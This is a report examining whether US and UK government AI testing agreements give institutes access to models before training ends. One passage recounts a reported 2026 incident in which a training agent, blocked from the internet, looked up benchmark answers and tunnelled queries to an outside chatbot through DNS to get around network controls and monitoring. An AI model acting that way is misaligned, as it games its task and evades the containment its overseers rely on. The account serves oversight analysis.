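# Do government AI testing agreements reach models before training ends?

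## Stages of model training and the institutes that test models

Under government AI testing agreements, companies that build AI models let a public body examine the models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The two bodies that hold such agreements with leading developers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has had three names since 2023 and is now called CAISSI. The US body announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". This wording doesn't specify whether a model is still in training when the government first sees it.

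### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output.

The first and longest phase is pretraining. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, the model predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Pretraining a frontier model can take weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but makes a poor product, because it tends to continue a piece of text rather than answer a question.

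During training, the software regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Developers save them largely so that engineers can restart from the last good copy if hardware fails or the run goes wrong. But a checkpoint is also a complete model that someone can load and test, so there is no technical reason for testing to wait until the run ends. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, relied on this. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubled. The company would first fine-tune the model, giving it a short burst of extra training to bring those capabilities out. For outside testers, this means that a raw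 pretraining checkpoint needs work before its test results are informative. Testing at each doubling can also leave a wide gap at the end, because the last scheduled test can fall when only a little over half of the final compute has been used.

The next stage is post-training. The developer trains the pretrained model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some harmful requests. Developers sometimes keep a version without the refusals, called a helpful-only model, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

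Post-training was once a light finishing step but can now be a major undertaking. In August 2026, OpenAI paused what eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) called its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run. Post-training also produces a series of snapshots, which are checkpoints that the developer makes available to run and test and may soon replace with better ones.

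The developer eventually chooses a release candidate, the version it intends to release unless testing turns up a reason not to. Public release follows, often in steps and with extra safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. Company staff can use a snapshot of the model for coding or research as soon as it is useful, which may be well before the developer chooses a release candidate.

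### Three grades of early access

Evidence that an institute received a model before release does not show that it received the model before training ended. If a developer stops training on 1 March, gives an institute the model on 8 March and releases it on 22 March, the institute has a lead time of 14 days and its work counts as pre-deployment testing, but it has seen nothing of the model in training. A longer lead time would not change that by itself, because a developer could hand over a model two months before release and still have finished training it the week before the handover.

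It helps to separate three grades of early access according to what the developer hands over.

| Grade | What the tester receives | State of training | What a worrying result can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-candidate access | The version the developer intends to ship | Planned training has stopped | The safeguards, the release date, or the decision to release |
| Snapshot access | A version from post-training that later versions will replace | More post-training is to come | The remaining post-training, and everything in the row above |
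| Mid-training access | A checkpoint from a run still under way | The run is still changing the weights | The run itself, which the developer can alter, pause or abandon |

Snapshot access is the hardest kind to match to a stage of training. In November 2025, UK AISI published alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The phrase means that the model was not yet public, but it does not establish whether training was still under way when the institute received the snapshot.

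It can be hard to tell whether a tester received a model before training ended, partly because developers keep details secret and partly because training may have no clear end. Post-training is usually a sequence of runs, and developers may stop one, inspect the result, adjust the tasks or the grading and start another. A copy taken between two runs is a snapshot from a finished run, while a copy taken an hour before the first run stopped is a checkpoint from a run under way. The two may be almost identical, and a tester would learn much the same from either. OpenAI's Astra is an example of how late changes can come. In August 2026 the journalist Alex Heath reported, in a passage that the newsletter thezvi reproduced, that the company had paused training of its "upcoming model" for two weeks. A tester who received a copy of Astra during the pause would have held a model that OpenAI was not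 training but still meant to train further.

Training can also continue after a model's release, in which case it has no single end date. In November 2024 the UK and US institutes published a joint evaluation of an "upgraded" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a new version of a model that was already public under the same name. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a second-hand account of OpenAI's compliance policy, the company revises its safety reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities, which implies that post-training can continue after release.

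It is therefore safer to count access as mid-training only when there is evidence that a planned run was still updating the model's weights at the time. Access to a snapshot without such evidence does not count, even if the developer went on to train its successors.

### Why the stage matters

A model can do harm during training, before anyone tests it for release, if the barriers around it fail. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using tools. These agents act on real computers while they are being trained.

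A developer may also use a model internally for weeks or months before release, giving it access to code and internal systems. OpenAI partly recognises the risk of such use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the danger is that a model circumvents oversight. In July 2026 the company suspended internal use of one of its models while it built new safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses the episode at length.

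The clearest example of a risk of harm arising during training dates from 20 September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026), a Press Trust of India story, quotes OpenAI's report of the incident at length. An agent in a training run was asked to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using biographical clues. It was supposed to work from a stored, offline copy of the web. When its search tool found nothing relevant, it used code to try other search engines, without success. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark for finding obscure information, so it downloaded the benchmark's dataset from the offline copy and looked for the answer among the decoded questions.

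That did not work either, and the agent began to probe the network. Its direct request to a public chatbot was blocked. But the training environment could still reach the internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and the agent found a public service that would pass questions to an outside chatbot through DNS queries. Its first attempts failed, but after it raised the waiting time in its script from 6 to 19 seconds, it received the answer "The capital of France is Paris." The agent then sent 18 more questions the same way. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in four it asked for ways to search the web or open a wider connection.

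The run should have stopped automatically, but staff had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI conceded that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. UK AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. OpenAI called the episode "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair on the facts it reported, since the agent leaked some clues from an exercise and got a few answers back.

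OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identified that model as an internal research model. An institute whose access begins with the release candidate would never have seen it, because OpenAI abandoned it during training. A tester with a checkpoint from mid-training might have noticed the agent's readiness to look for ways around a restriction, but a copy of the weights would not have revealed the hole in OpenAI's network controls.

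News accounts differ on what prompted the pause. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), noted that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI linked the decision to the 20 September run in a passage of its report that the Press Trust of India quoted. The company's own account is the better evidence, although the earlier incidents may well have added to the pressure.

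US agencies have since treated training as a source of risk in itself. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which agents under training or evaluation break out of the limits their operators set. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices include a risk assessment before a training run starts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps. All ten practices are voluntary, and notifying the government of an incident falls well short of letting it test the model.

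### The US and UK institutes

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after the president's executive order on AI that autumn, and placed it in NIST, the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI directives within a week of returning to office in January 2025, but the institute remained in place. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. It stayed in NIST and kept the job of testing models for national security risks, with more emphasis on foreign systems and American competitiveness.

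The change to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is harder to date. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing; Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces parts of the text. The agencies' guidance of 16 October used the new name, and later that month FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the centre as "recently renamed". The order probably led to the renaming, sometime between 29 September and 16 October, but this is an inference from the dates.

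The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park AI summit. The institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI and was housed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By 5 February 2024, UK AISI had reported starting pre-deployment testing, more than six months before its US counterpart announced its first agreements with developers. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share model access. In February 2025, the UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials.

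Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model at any stage. The US centre's remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations. In May 2025, shortly before he announced the centre's first renaming, Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Some developers say they want firmer rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company was pushing for mandatory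 national safety requirements and would support state legislation "until Congress acts".

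## What the US agreements promise

The US centre cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so its access depends on what each developer has agreed to provide. The public has never seen the agreements. The evidence consists of two announcements by NIST, a few company statements and some press reports. The announcements are NIST's own summaries, so the agreements may cover points that the announcements omit.

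### The 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a statement of intended cooperation that courts normally won't enforce. According to NIST, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute "to receive access to major new models" from the company "prior to and following their public release". The institute also promised joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks.

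This wording only requires access before public release, and "prior to" sets no minimum lead time. A company could meet it by giving the institute a finished model the evening before launch or a checkpoint six months earlier, in the middle of pretraining. The wording therefore permits mid-training access without promising it, and the announcement doesn't mention training or checkpoints. NIST would have had good reason to advertise an agreement to open training runs to the government. Its omission from the announcement is only weak evidence that the companies didn't agree to this, since a company could have asked NIST to keep such a term private.

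Tying access to public release also leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally, because they have no release date that the institute's access could come before.

"Major new models" is just as vague. NIST gave no threshold of computing power or capability and didn't say who decides whether a model qualifies. Either the parties counted the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 as a major new model, or Anthropic offered it for testing without having to.

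The announcement also does not specify which version of a model the institute should receive. An early snapshot, a release candidate and a helpful-only model can give quite different test results, and a company could supply any of them and still be providing access to the model. The announcement describes a "framework" for receiving access, which is weaker than a commitment to provide it, and the parties may have left the terms for each model to separate talks before each launch.

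The companies' own statements were no more specific about timing. SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models". In Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said the company would draw on the institute's expertise to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Taken literally, Clark's phrase is looser than NIST's, because a company can release a model to some customers well before deploying it widely. But he was speaking to the press and probably wasn't paraphrasing a clause of the agreement.

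Sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop judged that the memoranda went further because they allowed the government to review the models.

NIST did not say in its 2024 announcement what would happen if the institute tested a model and advised the company not to release it. It wrote only that the institute planned to "provide feedback" on "potential safety improvements", working closely with its UK counterpart, which leaves the release decision with the company. No published term obliges a developer to wait for the results before launch, to respond to them, or to tell the public if it goes ahead against the institute's advice. A few weeks after the signing, Haven (2024) wrote in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the effectiveness of the voluntary commitment "remains to be seen", and compared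 it with a 2023 agreement involving the UK institute.

The lack of a guaranteed consequence for a bad test result matters more when testers get access late. If a tester reports a problem during training, the developer has to change what it does next, which may take some extra computing time. Acting on the same report a week before launch means giving up the launch date, with customers waiting and competitors close behind. An agreement that guarantees neither early access nor a consequence for a bad result relies on the developer's goodwill when acting on the result is hardest.

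Developers have acted on some of the findings. In September 2025 NIST (2025) reported that the institute, by then renamed CAISI, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security issues in their systems. Both companies published blog posts on the improvements that followed. This is good evidence that the working relationship survived the change of administration and name. However, it shows little about what a company would do with a finding that gave it reason not to launch, because a company can fix a security flaw and still sell the product.

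### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI would carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" with them. It added that the agreements built on "previously announced partnerships", which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives to CAISI.

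News reports differ on which companies renegotiated their agreements with the centre. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described a renegotiated deal with those three companies, while Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 deals. The second account has better support, because NIST had announced the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships earlier and a spokesperson said they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

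The signing dates of the updated memoranda are unknown, as are the terms that changed. In 2024 NIST described the purpose of the agreements as advancing the science of AI safety. In 2026 it listed information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and of international competition. The public wording on access changed little. The 2026 agreements allow the government to evaluate models "before they are publicly available" and to assess them again after deployment. As in 2024, the wording defines access relative to public availability and does not mention training. If the renegotiation gave the government earlier access, the public wording does not show it.

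Public availability had become a less precise marker than it was in 2024. On 12 June, a directive from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau led to the worldwide suspension of public access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy. The *Complaint* adds that access to Mythos 5 returned at first only for a limited set of "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated, and that the bureau lifted all its controls on 30 June. The same month, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners vetted by the government, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026).

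A model that only selected partners can use is arguably not "publicly available". If so, a developer could give those partners a model before giving it to an institute and still comply with the published wording. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI, avoids this problem by counting the government's review period back from the date trusted partners get access.

The agreements also leave out some developers. Tom's Hardware wrote that all five major frontier laboratories were giving the government early access, but that count omits Meta, which develops its own large models. TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that Meta was not part of the May announcement.

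Two other features of the 2026 agreements were new to the public. The agreements provide for testing in classified environments, and NIST said that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part in the testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Classified testing probably allows evaluators to use questions that would themselves reveal secrets, for instance about weapons. It does not affect when the developer hands over the model, and it makes the public less likely to learn the results.

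The second was that the parties had drafted the agreements with "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". This leaves more room for mid-training access than any other published language. CAISI could perhaps ask for a checkpoint when a training run produced something alarming, without negotiating a new document. But the flexibility could also let a developer hand over a model later than usual because its launch schedule was tight. Which side can invoke the flexibility, and for what, would be clear only from the agreements' text.

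### More than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models

The May 2026 announcement gives only one figure. According to NIST, CAISI had by then carried out "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on "state-of-the-art" models that developers had not yet released. This doesn't establish that 40 models were tested before release.

The 40 evaluations could all be tests of models that were not yet public, or they could include tests of products already on sale, because the word "such" refers back to a sentence that covers evaluation before public availability, "post-deployment assessment and other research". The number of models tested may also be lower than 40. If CAISI tested one model for help with cyberattacks and again for help with biological weapons, it might well have counted two evaluations. NIST did not list the evaluations, date them or break them down by developer. If all of them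 came after the first memoranda, CAISI completed about two a month over 20 months, a respectable pace for a small centre. The total shows that the arrangement is in regular use, but it is little evidence of when the testing happens.

The reference to unreleased models is more informative. It means that on 5 May 2026 CAISI had finished testing at least two models that their developers had not released. But this doesn't show that CAISI gets models long before launch, since the developers might have planned to release both the following week.

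An unreleased model isn't necessarily still in training. Its developer may have finished training it and be waiting for better safeguards, may have built it only for internal research, or may have already replaced it with a later version. A developer may also finish a model and restrict who can use it. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), for example, reported in May that European governments were seeking access to models like Anthropic's Mythos for their own security tests. NIST didn't name the unreleased models, so Mythos may or may not have been among them.

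In all of these cases, CAISI could truthfully report that it had evaluated an unreleased model without ever having tested one during training. To confirm access during training, an outsider would need the date CAISI received its copy and the developer's training schedule, and NIST published neither.

The phrase "state-of-the-art" weakly suggests a model closer to the end of training than the beginning, because models generally improve as they train. But a half-trained next-generation model may already outperform everything on the market.

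### Why nobody outside can check the terms

Neither NIST nor any of the five companies appears to have published the text of any of the 2024 or 2026 agreements. No copy seems to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. This report therefore cannot quote any terms on access.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, criticized the 2024 agreements because they did not provide for "public transparency on AI testing and evaluation" and did not include every frontier AI company. The brief doesn't discuss the three newer agreements, announced that May, which covered more of these companies but not all of them. The criticism about transparency is fair, although the agreements evidently didn't forbid publication, since the US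 institute had published some of its results in 2024. The parties could decide case by case whether to publish.

The government then withdrew some of what it had made public. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that by 11 May, six days after the announcement, the link to it led to an error message. The link later redirected to CAISI's website, which, TNW noted, had general information about the centre's work at the time but none of the specifics. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters.

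The government gave no official explanation in the next two days. A source familiar with the situation told Axios that CAISI staff had been told to take the page down and given no reason. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to say on the record why the page was gone or whether the testing program was continuing.

The most likely explanation for the removal is a dispute over which part of the government should test AI models. TNW's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and factions friendly to industry. An industry source told Axios of a similar struggle between Commerce and the national security agencies. Senior officials also contradicted one another in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future AI models "just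 like an FDA drug", and other officials quickly played the remark down. NIST's announcement had described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. Leaving that claim online would have been awkward while other agencies contested it, but the link between the dispute and the removal is an inference.

Removing the announcement doesn't by itself cancel the agreements, and the page of the centre, now called CAISSI, still lists establishing voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. An email bulletin from NIST reproduces the announcement's opening paragraphs, including the sentence on renegotiation, so there is little doubt about what it contained. But the removal makes it harder to tell whether the government still stands by the wording.

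CAISI's test results may also have become less public. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The letter doesn't confirm the reports. If they are right, outsiders would lose their best remaining evidence on timing, since a published evaluation at least identifies the model and gives a date to compare with the model's release.

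The only attempt so far to obtain documents by legal means concerns a related arrangement, the voluntary review framework that agencies drew up under Executive Order 14409. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, participants and legal basis from four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It did not send a request to NIST or ask for CAISI's agreements with developers, so even a full response would not have included the 2024 or 2026 agreements, although the framework itself might have helped explain them.

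Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, after the agencies had produced nothing. Its complaint quotes an unnamed White House official as saying that just because things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still withheld the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

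The government's reply of 30 October is the best indication of how it would treat a request for the CAISI agreements. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarizes the letter and its index of records, the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. It claimed three exemptions for a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". One was the national security exemption, which is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August that the material was unclassified. Another 28 records were messages to AI laboratories about which trusted partners could use a model before release. For these, the government also claimed the exemption for confidential commercial information, arguing that the names came from the companies' customer lists.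 Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

A request to NIST for the CAISI agreements would probably meet the same objections. A developer could argue that the date it shares an unfinished model reveals its product schedule, and the government could argue that the terms for classified testing are sensitive. A request for the two 2024 memoranda would face fewer obstacles, since NIST did not mention classified work when it announced them and the parties have since replaced or updated both.

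## What the UK arrangements promise

The British arrangements are easier to examine than the American ones because the UK government has published its memoranda of understanding with three developers in full. It also published the outcome of the testing session at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit. However, the memoranda deal mostly with investment, science and public services. UK AISI was testing models before the government signed any of the memoranda, and the government doesn't appear to have published the terms on which the institute gets those models.

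### The Bletchley statement on testing

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome. It is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what the participants accepted, rather than a signed agreement.

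Developers accepted responsibility for designing and running safety tests on their own models and for finding technical ways to reduce the risks. Governments took responsibility for the overall framework, including standards, and planned to invest in their own testing capacity. Governments also recognized an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluations take place, especially for dangers to national security and public safety, and planned to share the results with other countries where developers would deploy the model.

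On timing, the participants agreed only that tests should happen before and after deployment. The statement includes the phrase "across the AI life cycle", but in a sentence about shared responsibility for safety, which gives outsiders no role in training.

No company promised in the statement to give a model to anyone. The closest it comes to a promise of access is that the participants welcomed collaboration on external evaluation of models before deployment and had a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving judgments about safety solely to the companies. That fairly describes what governments said about their own role, but the companies promised much less.

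Press accounts went further than the statement. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. The statement names ten companies and contains no such agreement. The four may have made a separate promise in private, or reporters may have mistaken the shared ambition for a commitment. The wording on timing in any private promise is unknown.

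The statement also limited the governments' role in outside evaluations to models "developed within their countries", with other governments collaborating as appropriate. American companies develop most frontier models, so on this wording the US government had the stronger claim to oversee their testing. The statement did preserve governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but that right is not the same as early access to a model. The first task the UK gave its new institute was to have tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. For that it needed foreign companies to cooperate, and in 2026 it turned out to need the US government's cooperation too.

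### Slow access in early 2024

UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but it did not make clear which models it had received. In late April, Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet provided the pre-release access they had agreed to, as Computer Weekly recounted the following month. Both reports can be true, since the institute could have started work with the fourth developer. But together they make it unlikely that early access was routine six months after Bletchley.

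Several companies had urged the institute to be clearer about its timelines, according to a story in The Verge Today about the partnership that the UK and US institutes formed that April. The story also reported that the UK had begun testing some models, though it was unclear whether it could test the more recent ones. The companies' request was reasonable, because a developer with a launch date needs to know how long an outside test will take and what happens if the testers find something in the last week. But it doesn't explain a refusal to share anything at all, because an institute could test an earlier snapshot without affecting the launch schedule.

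Computer Weekly asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, whether voluntary commitments were enough given the access problem. DSIT replied that the agreements reached that day at the next summit, in Seoul, "speak for themselves".

In June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to test before release. This is the institute's first pre-release test where the model is publicly known. The UK had no published memorandum with Anthropic at the time and did not sign one until eight months later. The institute's access therefore didn't originate in the memoranda, so the lack of an access clause in some of them is weaker evidence that it has no access.

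### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the Seoul summit, are the only text in this series of government agreements that mentions training directly. The British and South Korean governments, as hosts, announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies from around the world had agreed to them. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organizations had joined by February 2025.

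In the first commitment, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the AI lifecycle. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the wording, which calls for assessment before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". Because "as appropriate" applies only to the training stage, a company that skipped the assessment before deployment would break the commitment, but it could defend skipping one during training by saying it had not thought one appropriate.

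The commitments set out what "organisations" will do and make each developer responsible for assessing its own models. A developer can meet the part about training by testing checkpoints itself, without sharing the results outside the company. OpenAI's early policy of testing at each doubling of effective compute would have satisfied that part without giving any government access to a model.

Under the commitment, companies weighing risks should consider the results of internal and external evaluations where appropriate, and the text gives home governments as one example of an external evaluator. A company should therefore take account of any government results it has, but it does not have to let the government run evaluations. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is also the US government, so even a generous reading of the clause would do little for UK AISI.

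Companies could also tell governments about a training run without handing over the model. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) reads the promise to assess risks during training together with a separate Seoul commitment on transparency, and asks what a company should disclose while a run is under way. Its proposals include:

- the location and ownership of the computing clusters used for the run, their main energy source and their total computing power;
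- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures in place;
- the internal teams and outside bodies due to carry out evaluations, the resources they have, and how many weeks or months they will get.

The last item would be especially useful to a government that wanted to test a model early. An institute that knew a large run had started, and how long the evaluators would have, could ask for a checkpoint before the run finished. An outsider could use the same information to work out whether anyone had tested the model before training ended. But these are proposals for interpreting the commitments, which don't themselves require companies to report any of it.

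### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025 DSIT agreed a memorandum with each of three leading developers. All three memoranda are short and state that they are voluntary and not legally binding, but they differ considerably on access.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first of the UK arrangements, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. Its one sentence on testing commits DSIT and Anthropic to "continue their research collaboration" through the company's partnership with UK AISI, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and reduce those risks. The sentence doesn't mention access to models or any stage of development.

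The memorandum is more specific about economic information. Anthropic is to use its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models, to inform the government about AI's effects on the economy. Such data can only come from models already in use. Most of the rest of the memorandum concerns public services, supply chains and start-ups. The most useful word on access is "continue", which shows that the parties were relying on an existing arrangement.

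OpenAI's memorandum followed on 21 July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section headed "technical information exchange", in which the parties agree to collaborate on understanding capabilities and security risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI to develop "a new technical information sharing programme", so the programme is optional. Under this wording, it could cover training plans and early test results, or only briefings about products already on sale.

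The OpenAI memorandum mentions training once, in its section on infrastructure. OpenAI and the government may work together to strengthen the UK's capabilities in "training, evaluating, and deploying next-generation models". The passage is about data centers and AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure. British officials might find it easier to approach a developer that trained a model in Britain, but the memorandum doesn't link training there to officials' access.

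Of the three arrangements, only the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published on 11 December 2025, promises access to models. Under it, the company will provide UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". This promise is firmer than anything in the other two, and it isn't qualified by "may". The parties also agreed to exchange more technical information on frontier capabilities, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. This gives UK AISI a very good opportunity to learn about a model in training, since the earliest signs of acceleration would probably appear inside the company.

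The memorandum doesn't define "priority" or mention release, deployment or training. Elsewhere it uses nearly the same phrase, promising British scientists "priority access" to existing tools such as AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA, and WeatherNext, a forecasting model. If the word has the same meaning in the security section, UK AISI could have priority over other outside bodies and still receive a model after Google had finished training it. "Technical access" suggests something deeper than ordinary use of a product, but it doesn't specify when that access would begin.

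The memorandum lasts 36 months from the last signature, so it should run until about the end of 2028, while the other two have no end date. It is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The parties state that the text doesn't affect "any existing or future binding agreements", and the other two memoranda have a similar line. Such clauses are standard, but they leave room for a contract on confidentiality or access that the public hasn't seen.

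On the same day, Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced a second memorandum, on research. Its text doesn't appear to be public, and the two parties summarized it differently. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists "sharing access to our proprietary models, data and ideas". UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions "shared access to data and ideas" but not to models. The difference may only reflect editing, since UK AISI also mentioned the two parties' existing work on testing models.

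One subject of the joint research is the monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Access to checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, would help researchers look for when the reasoning became less informative. But they could also learn a lot from finished models, and neither announcement mentions checkpoints. Research on the other subjects, AI's effects on the economy and on users' well-being, depends less on access to unfinished models.

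### Microsoft, and the limits of what ministers disclose

Microsoft joined UK AISI's partners in May 2026, when it announced agreements with the institute and its US counterpart. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that both agreements would involve work to test its frontier models. It describes the UK work as research on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, on safeguards against them, and on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* gives almost the same list. Neither announcement specifies when the institute would receive a model, and neither party appears to have published the agreement.

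Ministers have been clearer than the memoranda that testing begins before release. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute evaluates models "both pre and post deployment" in voluntary collaboration with developers. He said it had evaluated over 30 models since November 2023, a total that combines tests before and after release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

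In a question reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-deployment access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". If ministers won't confirm which models the institute received before release, they are unlikely to disclose which ones it received during training.

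### How the UK and US wording compares

The table compares the British texts with the public wording of the American ones. For unpublished agreements, the wording comes from the parties' announcements.

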